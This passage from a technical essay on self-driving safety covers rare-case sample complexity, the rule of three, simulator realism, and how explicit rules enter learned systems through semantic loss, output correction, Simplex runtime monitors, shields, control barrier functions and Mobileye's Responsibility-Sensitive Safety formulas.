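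Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that the contrast is weaker in practice. An end-to-end network has some bias too, because it must fit on the car's onboard computer, and a modular car can reduce its bias with an extra component that bypasses the list. They cite Waymo as evidence that an engineered system's bias can be small enough for safe driving. In 2024 they knew of no car that had become safe enough by reducing variance through data collection alone.

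### A tractor at the roadside

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) estimated how many examples an end-to-end system needs. Let ε be the highest acceptable chance of failure per example. A finished system that fails at twice that rate will fail, on average, once in every 1/(2ε) examples. Testers who use far fewer examples will probably see no failures, so they cannot tell this system from an acceptable one. Just checking an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

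Now suppose that a car hits another vehicle only if the vehicle is in a dangerous position (D) and the detector misses it (M):

P(D and M) = P(D) × P(M | D)

The last term, the chance of a miss when the vehicle is in a dangerous position, is hard to measure because such moments are rare. The paper assumes this chance is no larger than P(M), the chance of missing a vehicle anywhere in the image. Engineers can measure P(M) on every vehicle the cameras record, including parked ones.

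Tractors, for example, are rare vehicles that cameras record at the roadside far more often than directly ahead. A network trained only on a human driver's steering and braking learns almost nothing from a roadside tractor, because the driver did not react to it. A detector trained to mark every vehicle learns from each recorded tractor, and can use what it has learned when one pulls out.

The saving grows when several faults must coincide. Suppose a failure requires T faults, and the earlier faults raise the probability of each one by a factor of at most c. Then

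P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If three faults each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three faults would establish this bound with 95% confidence. Testing an end-to-end system to the same level would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. Each further safeguard with the same fault probability would multiply the end-to-end figure by about a million but barely change the 16 million, which is why the paper calls the difference exponential.

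How often a camera and a radar both miss the same vehicle depends heavily on how often the radar misses vehicles that the camera has missed. If each sensor misses one vehicle in a million and their errors are independent, both miss one vehicle in 10¹². If the radar misses half of the vehicles that the camera misses, both miss one vehicle in two million.

The assumption about position is also questionable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend it by arguing that vehicles in dangerous positions are close, and so easier to detect, and that rare types of vehicle are more often at the side of the road. But an overturned lorry often lies across the lanes. Because most vehicles directly ahead are ordinary cars, the assumption could hold on average even if the detector missed every overturned lorry.

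Finally, the paper assumes that the car almost never fails while all its parts work properly. It gives a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. The same category would include any situation the engineers built no part to handle, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Much of the advantage in training comes from labelling the tractor rather than from writing rules about it. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledged in 2024 that an end-to-end network can have a second output that lists the surrounding road users. They suspected that Tesla was training a network this way, with help from 2,000 laser scanners it had bought. Such a network would also learn from roadside tractors. But its steering need not depend on the list, so nobody could bound its failures by multiplying the probabilities in the same way.

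### Fixing 900 rare cases

The 2024 essay also estimates how long a company would need to eliminate rare failures by collecting examples of them. In its work with carmakers, Mobileye aims for one critical intervention by a human driver per 10 million hours. According to public data cited in the essay, Tesla's software at the time needed one roughly every 10 hours. The essay supposes that a company has already reached one per 1 million hours and wants to reach one per 10 million.

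Suppose a car still fails in 1,000 kinds of rare case, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Together they cause failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and cutting that to 10⁻⁷ means fixing 900 of them. If a million cars each drive one hour a day, the fleet meets one such case a day. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that fixing the 900 will take "around 3 years".

That assumes the fleet keeps finding one new case a day. In fact discoveries slow down as the company fixes cases. When k cases remain, the fleet meets one of them k/1,000 times a day on average, so the expected wait is 1,000/k days. The total is

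1,000/1,000 + 1,000/999 + … + 1,000/101 ≈ 2,300 days

or 6.3 years. The first 100 fixes take about 105 days and the last 100 take about 690.

The estimate optimistically assumes that the company fixes each case the first time it occurs and breaks nothing else. It also assumes that fixing one case never fixes another, which is too pessimistic because a network that learns to avoid overturned lorries would probably also avoid some overturned caravans. The time also depends on fleet size, and ten million cars would finish in about 230 days.

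The amount of experience needed depends most on how many kinds of rare danger there are, and according to the essay, nobody knows how the tail of rare cases is structured. In each row below, a million cars start with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and end at 10⁻⁷.

| Kinds of rare case | Probability of each per hour | Kinds to fix | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 9 | 19 days |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 900 | 6.3 years |
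| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 900,000 | about 6,300 years |

To tell which row it is in, a company would have to look at how often its failures repeat, because its overall failure rate alone is not enough.

In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) wrote that each tenfold improvement is harder than the last. In the 1,000-case example, the next tenfold improvement, from 100 cases to 10, would take a little over six years, the same as the first. But their claim is plausible for real roads, where some cases are more common than others, because the fleet encounters the common ones first and the rest take longer to turn up.

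### When one example is not enough

A network may also need to see a rare case many times before it learns it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, trace this to the fact that driving often has several right answers. One driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and each example pushes the network's weights towards what that driver did. The pushes cancel out on average but leave a random drift. After T examples the drift is about √(T/d), where d is the number of values in the input, while a rare case with probability p has pushed the weights the right way by about pT. The useful push exceeds the drift only if

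T > 1/(d × p²)

so a case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

Their proof covers a small network with one hidden layer, in a made-up task where 90% of the examples are of one common type and have a random label. They conjecture that the problem is worse in large networks, but have not shown it. The proof also assumes that the network is trained on each type of case as often as it occurs naturally, but engineers can train it on rare cases more often.

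*Driving The Long Tail*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, describes Meteor, an AI agent that Mobileye now uses to improve its learned models. Meteor examines a model's failures and proposes a description of each kind, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. It then retrieves similar scenes from millions of hours of recordings, or generates new ones, and checks whether the model fails on those too. If it does, the scenes are added to the training data. Mobileye's argument in 2026 is therefore more against learning from whatever a fleet happens to record than against learning itself.

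### The rule of three

Even a company that had fixed every dangerous case would still have to show it. If a car fails with probability r in any hour, its chance of driving n hours without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, testers need a failure-free run so long that a car failing at rate r would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

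The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r. For Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, it requires 30 million hours without a failure. A million customers' cars, each driven an hour a day, would cover that in a month, but 100 test cars running day and night would need 34 years.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, so the required distance is almost the same. Waymo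 (2026) reports about 270 million autonomous miles, but analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, which makes the national rate a poor comparison.

A fleet that has had fatal crashes needs far more driving to demonstrate its safety than one that has had none. Showing that its death rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles. A large fleet can therefore show that it injures fewer people long before it can show that it kills fewer. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the company changes the software in a way that could affect safety.

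### Rare events made to order

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation. In a simulator, engineers can stage a one-in-a-billion-hours event a thousand times in an afternoon. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera images and laser-scanner readings. Engineers can alter a recorded drive or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of simulated miles and stresses that the surrounding traffic must react to the simulated car, which does not happen in a replayed recording.

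The simulator is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can draw on events that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo also uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text, to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. This general knowledge from pretraining weakens Mobileye's calculation, which treats every rare case as new until the fleet encounters it. Any one car will rarely encounter an overturned lorry, but there are many videos of overturned lorries. However, we can't tell from pretraining alone how reliably a car will use what it has learned.

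A simulator helps only if the car behaves in it as it would on the road. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, proposes a way to measure this. Raquel Urtasun heads Waabi, a self-driving company that relies heavily on simulation. Her team recreates a real drive in the simulator, runs the same driving software and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

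Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. Comparing matched drives is a better test than comparing totals, such as the number of hard brakes. Urtasun points out that the totals could agree even if the car braked for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and for scraps of tyre on the road.

But rare errors may barely change an average. A simulator that reproduced 997 drives perfectly and got three completely wrong, with a relative distance of 1, would also score 99.7%. The drives Waabi shows are routine lane changes and merges. More fundamentally, nobody can compare a simulated event with a real one that has never been recorded, and developers need a simulator most for those events.

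Koopman raised a related problem in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" He also said that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every hazard. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety agency, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data to both build and validate such models. Waymo responded by citing its crash record, which is evidence of how its cars drive but not of which dangers its simulator omits.

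A company could test its simulator for omissions by fixing the list of simulated scenarios on a certain date and counting how many of the fleet's later surprises were already on it. It could also estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, using a method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If a fleet has logged 500 surprises, and 40 of them are of kinds that have occurred only once, that chance is about 40/500, or 8%. The estimate depends on how people sort surprises into kinds, but if it stayed high as the log grew, that would suggest the simulator was missing a lot.

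### Does hand-built structure need less testing?

With an explicit rule, a car may not need to learn a case from experience, but engineers still have to test whether it handles that case. "Don't run into big things" applies to overturned lorries from the first day, and if perception detects large solid objects of every kind, the rule might make hundreds of the 900 fixes unnecessary. But the rule of three doesn't take the car's design into account, so testers who treat a hybrid car as a black box need the same 30 million hours as they would for an end-to-end one.

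To get by with less data, engineers must test the parts separately and rely on the assumptions of the 2016 paper, which themselves take a lot of data to check. In the earlier example, the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million. To show by counting that the radar does almost as well as usual on vehicles the camera has missed (c = 1.1), engineers would need about 2.7 million such vehicles. The cameras would have to encounter 2.7 trillion vehicles to miss that many, which is as many as engineers would need to test the two sensors together.

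The reduction in required experience therefore comes entirely from assuming that the parts fail nearly independently, and engineers have to justify that assumption in some other way. Physics can provide part of the justification, since darkness affects a camera but not a radar. Engineers can also create conditions that defeat the camera, on a test track or in a simulator, and measure how well the radar works. This is an advantage over an end-to-end network, which has no separate parts to test this way. Testing the parts does not help with failures that occur while every part works as designed. If nobody thought to write a rule for a police officer waving cars through a red light, tests of the detector and the braking rule will not reveal the gap.

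## How can explicit rules be combined with a learned model?

Engineers can put explicit rules in a learned model's training, in its output layer, in a runtime monitor that checks each action, or in an ordinary program that calls the model for some steps. A rule used only in training makes some errors less common, while a rule applied as the system runs can stop an individual error if its inputs are correct.

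### Rules in training: semantic loss

Suppose a network looks at a traffic light and gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "green" a probability of 0.5. It scores each label separately, so nothing makes the numbers add up to 1. The engineers know that exactly one of the two lights must be on (leaving amber aside). If the two labels are independent, the probability that the network's answer obeys this rule is

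P(rule) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5

The first product is the chance of red without green, and the other is the chance of green without red. The semantic loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. It would be 0 if the rule were certain to hold. Training then minimises

total error = ordinary error + w × semantic loss

where w sets how much the rule matters. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) defined the loss for any logical rule: add up the probabilities of all the combinations of labels that satisfy the rule, and take the negative logarithm. Rewording a rule without changing its meaning leaves this loss unchanged, which is not true of older penalties based on degrees of truth.

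If r and g are the probabilities of "red" and "green", then P(rule) = r + g − 2rg. Its slope with respect to g is 1 − 2r = −0.2, so training lowers g. Its slope with respect to r is 1 − 2g = 0, so r stays the same until g falls below 0.5, and then rises. The loss reaches 0 when r is 1 and g is 0, but it would also be 0 with r at 0 and g at 1, because the rule only requires that exactly one light is on. On its own, the penalty makes the network more confident in whichever answer it already rated more likely, so the network can learn that the light was green only from labelled examples.

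Extra confidence is useful when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised the network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, the rule made almost no difference.

The penalty had a larger effect on a task with a complicated rule. A network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the rule required the marked edges to form an unbroken path. The penalty raised the share of answers that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Even after training with the penalty, 30% of the answers broke the rule, which is too many for a driver to rely on such a route planner.

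More recent results suggest that many tasks gain little from semantic loss. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used language models to write the rules as logical formulas. Where the formulas were right, adding semantic loss changed the average F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by no more than about 0.02. The exceptions were heavily constrained tasks such as sudoku, which gained 0.11 to 0.15. The other tasks probably gained little because ordinary training had already taught the networks to avoid most forbidden combinations.

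Most of the computation goes into finding P(rule). With 41 yes-or-no labels, there are about 2.2 trillion combinations, far too many to add up at every training step. Xu and colleagues instead convert the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications. A computer can evaluate this circuit quickly, but for some rules, building it is intractable in theory.

Researchers also disagree about the assumption that the labels are independent. Suppose glare hides the colour of a light. A sensible estimate is a 50% chance of red alone and a 50% chance of green alone, which satisfies the rule. A network with independent labels can only give each light a 50% chance of being on, which implies a 25% chance that both are on and a 25% chance that neither is. The semantic loss penalises this answer and pushes the network to pick a colour. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) defends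 the assumption with experiments in which it helped learning, and attributes earlier criticism to a non-standard version of the loss. A few months later, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) that such models can never express uncertainty over certain combinations, so they cannot detect when they reach right answers through wrong concepts. Both findings can be true, but the proof matters more for a car or a hospital, since a car should slow down when a light's colour is uncertain.

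### Rules in the output layer

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested how often networks break simple rules about road scenes. They used 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which people had marked road users and traffic lights with labels such as "pedestrian", "crossing" and "left pavement". The researchers wrote 243 rules about which of the 41 labels can occur together. Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels, such as a red and a green light. Under another, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations.

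The researchers had to choose the rules carefully. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians do not always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards the car and away from it, because the people labelling the data had sometimes broken it by mistake.

Six leading networks of the time broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, and all six sometimes labelled a light as both red and green. But the 90% figure probably overstates how often the networks contradicted themselves. Two of the rules require every prediction to name a road user or light, and to give a road user a location. A prediction with no labels breaks both, and the average prediction broke about two rules. Many violations may therefore come from predictions in which no label scored high enough to count. This would also explain why the share of predictions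 that broke a rule rose to 99% when the researchers counted only labels with a score above 0.9.

Giunchiglia and colleagues first trained the networks with a penalty for breaking the rules. Accuracy usually improved, but the number of rule-breaking predictions did not fall significantly. They then corrected each prediction by searching for a permitted set of labels close to the original. Changing as few labels as possible made all six networks slightly less accurate. When the search instead gave more weight to keeping the labels that a network usually gets right, accuracy never fell, but it rose by at most 0.18 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

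The table gives the results for the network that did best overall.

| Version of the network | Accuracy score | Predictions obey all 243 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.78 | Rarely |
| Penalty in training | 31.78 | Rarely |
| Output corrected with fewest changes | 30.56 | Always |
| Output corrected by reliability of labels | 30.78 | Always |
| Penalty and correction by reliability | 31.81 | Always |

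The penalty produced nearly all of the extra accuracy, while the correction alone provided the guarantee. The researchers reported the best of several settings for each version, so differences this small may partly be luck. The evidence that rules can be enforced without reducing accuracy is stronger than the evidence that enforcing them improves it.

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a software package that adds a correcting layer to any network. The engineer lists the rules in a text file, either as logical statements or as inequalities, such as "a patient's maximum haemoglobin is at least the minimum". The layer can be added to a finished network, even one whose inner workings the user cannot change, or included during training so that the network learns with the correction in place. *PiShield* reports that including the layer during training raised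 the accuracy score on the ROAD-R videos from 0.288 to 0.303, with similar gains in predicting gene functions and generating artificial data tables.

No known method finds the lowest-penalty correction quickly in every case. For the ROAD-R rules, an existing solver found it in about a millisecond, which is quick enough for a car.

A corrected prediction is consistent with the rules, but it may still be false. Suppose a network gives "crossing" a score of 0.52 and "pedestrian" 0.45, and reports only labels above 0.5. Its output then includes "crossing" but nobody who could be crossing, which breaks a rule. The layer can repair this by adding "pedestrian" or by deleting "crossing". If the network is equally reliable on both labels, the method that did best on ROAD-R assigns a penalty of 0.55 to adding "pedestrian" and 0.52 to deleting "crossing", so it deletes "crossing". Both repairs satisfy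 the rule, but this one is much more dangerous because it removes the car's only warning. Engineers could instead set the penalties according to the harm an error would do, which would probably lower the accuracy score but make the car safer.

### Runtime monitors

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime monitors. The monitor would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

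The F-16 system follows the Simplex design, in which an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine. A simple backup controller can do little more than bring the machine to safety, but engineers have verified that it does so. A monitor switches control between the two.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no brakes could prevent the crash. The monitor therefore checks whether the car could still stop. With a deceleration of a and a distance of d to the wall, the highest safe speed is

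v = √(2ad)

If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and the wall is 25 metres away, the car can stop in time from a speed of at most 20 m/s. A real monitor would switch to braking a little earlier, to allow for delays.

This guarantee does not depend on what the advanced controller proposes, so a company can retrain its network without repeating the proof about the monitor. A record of failure-free miles, by contrast, loses much of its value when the software changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller may propose anything but the monitor determines whether the proposal takes effect. Waymo's validation layer and Mobileye's driving rules also check what a planner proposes.

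The guarantee depends on the monitor's model of the world. On ice, the same car might slow by only 2 m/s every second and need 100 metres to stop instead of 25. The monitor would switch far too late, even though the proof was correct. It would also fail to act if the sensors missed the wall.

False alarms are the main drawback. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and then it could not prevent any collisions. The designers measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A driverless car has no driver to switch the monitor off, but needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

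Simplex also needs a backup that is safe in every situation where it might take over. A slow robot can stop, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous for a car. In medicine, blocking a prescription may leave a patient untreated, so the backup is usually a person. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed that engineers don't need to prove the backup safe in advance if the system checks it during operation. In their case study, this approach kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

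Early versions of Simplex never returned control to the advanced controller after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the network resume control and retrained it on the situations that had caused trouble. They tested this on a rover and on an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Returning control matters for the pancreas because a patient could hardly use a device that stayed in its crudest mode permanently after one alarm.

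In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put a monitor on a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor used only distances from a laser scanner, so errors in interpreting camera images could not affect it. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s closer in, and stopped the rover at the shortest range. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and it still finished the course.

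In the normal run that the researchers describe, the monitor changed nothing. The network never commanded more than 1 m/s, so neither speed cap could affect it. The tests show that the monitor works in two kinds of emergency, but the researchers did not compare the number of collisions with and without it over many runs. They also kept the safety zones at the sides small, because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide. Designers of a monitor for cars would face the same trade-off on narrow streets between a useful safety margin and the car's ability to move.

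Computation speed can also be a problem. In the same study, a network balanced a pendulum that needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This is risky in a real machine because the program may have to try an action to find out that it is dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield that prevents such actions during and after learning.

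Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. To save energy, a program learns when to open the inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Each second, up to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Once the valve opens, up to 6 litres can enter before it can close again, so the shield blocks the program from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

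A computer works out the shield in advance by treating the task as a game in which the environment sets the flow of water, within the stated limits, and the controller sets the valve's position. The computer finds every state from which the controller can avoid disaster whatever the environment does. The shield then allows exactly those actions that lead only to such states. It can give the learning program a list of safe actions, or check the program's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the specification and forbids nothing that it could safely allow.

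The proof covers only environments that behave as the engineers described. If someone installed a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, 9 litres could enter in three seconds and a tank at 93 would overflow. The learning program may also depend on its shield. If the shield replaces each unsafe action and the program receives the reward for the safe one, the program never learns to avoid the unsafe action. Engineers therefore cannot safely remove the shield after training, however well the shielded program has performed.

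The tank game has 602 states, while a description of traffic with ten features, each with ten possible values, has 10 billion. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software library that builds shields from a simplified model containing only the features that matter for safety. That can make the calculation feasible, but someone has to decide which features matter. If they left cyclists out of the model of a junction, the resulting shield would not account for them.

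### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the learned controller's action completely, which in a car might mean sudden full braking. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every action must meet:

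rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that increases with h and equals 0 when h is 0. The system may approach the limit quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and may not cross it. A filter selects the action closest to the learned model's proposal among those that meet the condition.

For example, a robot that is 5 metres from a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away has a margin, h, of 3 metres. If α(h) = h, its speed towards the wall in metres per second may not exceed its margin in metres, so the limit is 3 m/s. If the model proposes 4 m/s, the filter reduces it to 3 m/s, but it would leave a proposal of 1 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 1 m/s when the robot is 3 metres from the wall, and to 0 at 2 metres. If an error leaves the robot at 1.9 metres, h is −0.1 and the condition makes it back away at 0.1 m/s or more. Engineers like the method partly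 because it can recover from small errors in this way.

The example assumes that the robot can change speed as fast as the filter requires. If its brakes can slow it by only 1 m/s every second, it needs 4.5 metres to stop from 3 m/s, but it has only 3 metres. The formula for the car and the wall gives a safe speed of √(2 × 1 × 3), or about 2.4 m/s. Engineers have to build such limits into h. Ames and colleagues describe one method, which is to calculate how the robot would move if it braked fully from its present state and use the smallest margin along the way as h.

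The filter also relies on perception. If the sensor reports 6 metres instead of 5, the margin appears to be 4 metres and the filter lets the model's 4 m/s through.

A filter can combine hard and soft constraints. In the cruise control that Ames and colleagues describe, the speed set by the driver is a soft constraint and the gap to the vehicle ahead is a hard one, with

h = D − τv

where D is the gap, v is the car's speed and τ is the minimum gap in seconds. At 20 m/s and with a two-second gap, h reaches zero at 40 metres. The filter gives up the driver's chosen speed whenever it conflicts with the gap. Two hard constraints can also conflict, for example if a lorry is closing in from behind while the car ahead brakes. Then no action may satisfy both, and the engineers must have decided beforehand which one gives way.

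### Programs that call the model

Some language models, such as OpenAI's o3, can run Python programs, but the model controls whether to run one and may skip the calculation. Engineers can instead write a program that fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only for those that need it, such as reading free text. Databases, solvers and fixed procedures handle the other steps.

A program for a child's medicine, at 15 milligrams per kilogram, might work like this:

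1. The model finds the child's weight in the notes and returns the number and the unit exactly as written, here 44 pounds.
2. The program converts this to 20 kilograms and checks it against the normal range for the child's age.
3. It looks up the dose per kilogram and the maximum dose in a drug database.
4. It multiplies and gets 300 milligrams.
5. It compares the drug with the child's allergies and other medicines.
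6. The model drafts a note to the doctor, and the program inserts the dose itself.

The program runs every check for every child and does the arithmetic correctly, but the facts it uses are only as reliable as the model that supplies them. If the model misread 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, the range check for a five-year-old would stop the order. But if the model found an old weight of 16 kilograms, the check would probably accept it, and the child would get 240 milligrams instead of 300.

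A very simple program can repeat the allergy list directly before every question. In RxEval, this repetition removed most of the allergy errors. The program can also compare the model's answer with the list, which would have caught all of the allergy errors.

Symbolic software also does some steps much better than a neural network. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the example of unification, which finds values for a rule's variables that make the rule fit a particular case. A short algorithm does this exactly, but it is notoriously difficult to build into a neural network. They suggest that, at least for now, it is more practical to leave unification to a symbolic program.

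A program that applies explicit rules can take a model's uncertainty into account if the model passes it probabilities. Suppose a network reads a speed-limit sign as 80 with probability 0.6 and as 30 with probability 0.4, and the car is travelling at 50. A program that receives only the more likely reading will treat the speed as legal. One that receives both probabilities can calculate a 40% chance that the car is speeding, and slow it down. In one hybrid described by d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, a neural network supplies probabilities to a program written in ProbLog, a language for logical reasoning under uncertainty. NeuroSymLand, a drone-landing system cited in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, similarly turns a network's output into statements with probabilities, and reasons about safety before the drone lands. The approach works only if the probabilities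 are realistic. A network that wrongly gave the 80 reading a probability of 0.999 would mislead either program.

In a Tower of Hanoi experiment at Tufts University, a hybrid of this kind, with a symbolic planner, easily beat two purely learned systems. The planner may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers compared different models rather than one model with and without a planner. The puzzle also suits a planner unusually well because its rules are complete and never change.

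Hospital cases do not always fit a program's fixed steps. If a child's notes contain no weight, the dosing program stops, whereas a capable model might find a recent weight in a scanned letter or suggest asking a parent. Engineers can add a branch for each such case, but only if they anticipate it. Fixed steps can also become obsolete. For example, a program may split a long record into pieces because an older model could not read it whole. A newer model that could read the whole record may then miss a connection between two pieces. The conversion from pounds and the allergy check do not become obsolete in this way, because a better model gains nothing from skipping them.

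## Can safe driving be written down as a formula?

A runtime monitor can block a dangerous manoeuvre only if engineers have defined "dangerous" precisely enough for a computer to check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all of Mobileye, proposed the best-known definition for cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by logging miles, because they estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to prove a rate of one death per billion hours of driving.

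RSS does not promise that a car will never crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It does this by turning the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
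4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### The following distance

For the first rule, imagine that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. The smallest safe gap is then

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

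or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

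Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. If engineers assume that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to about 42 metres. The proof holds under either assumption, so engineers need other evidence to choose between them.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". During its response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe.

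In the proof, the two cars cannot touch while the gap between them is safe. When the gap stops being safe, it equals d, which the formula defines as just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop. The cars therefore stay apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving machines, to check this result for cars driving in line.

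RSS defines a minimum sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars that are side by side and drifting toward each other must stop drifting, while a car that is catching up with another must brake.

A car can work out its proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. A rule that required accelerating away from a car approaching fast from behind could conflict with braking for the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and prove that no collisions would occur if every road user complied, an outcome they call "utopia".

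### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Suppose the car in front is travelling at 25 m/s but the sensors measure 30. With b_min = 6, the driverless car keeps a gap of 42 metres when the formula requires 59 for the true speed.

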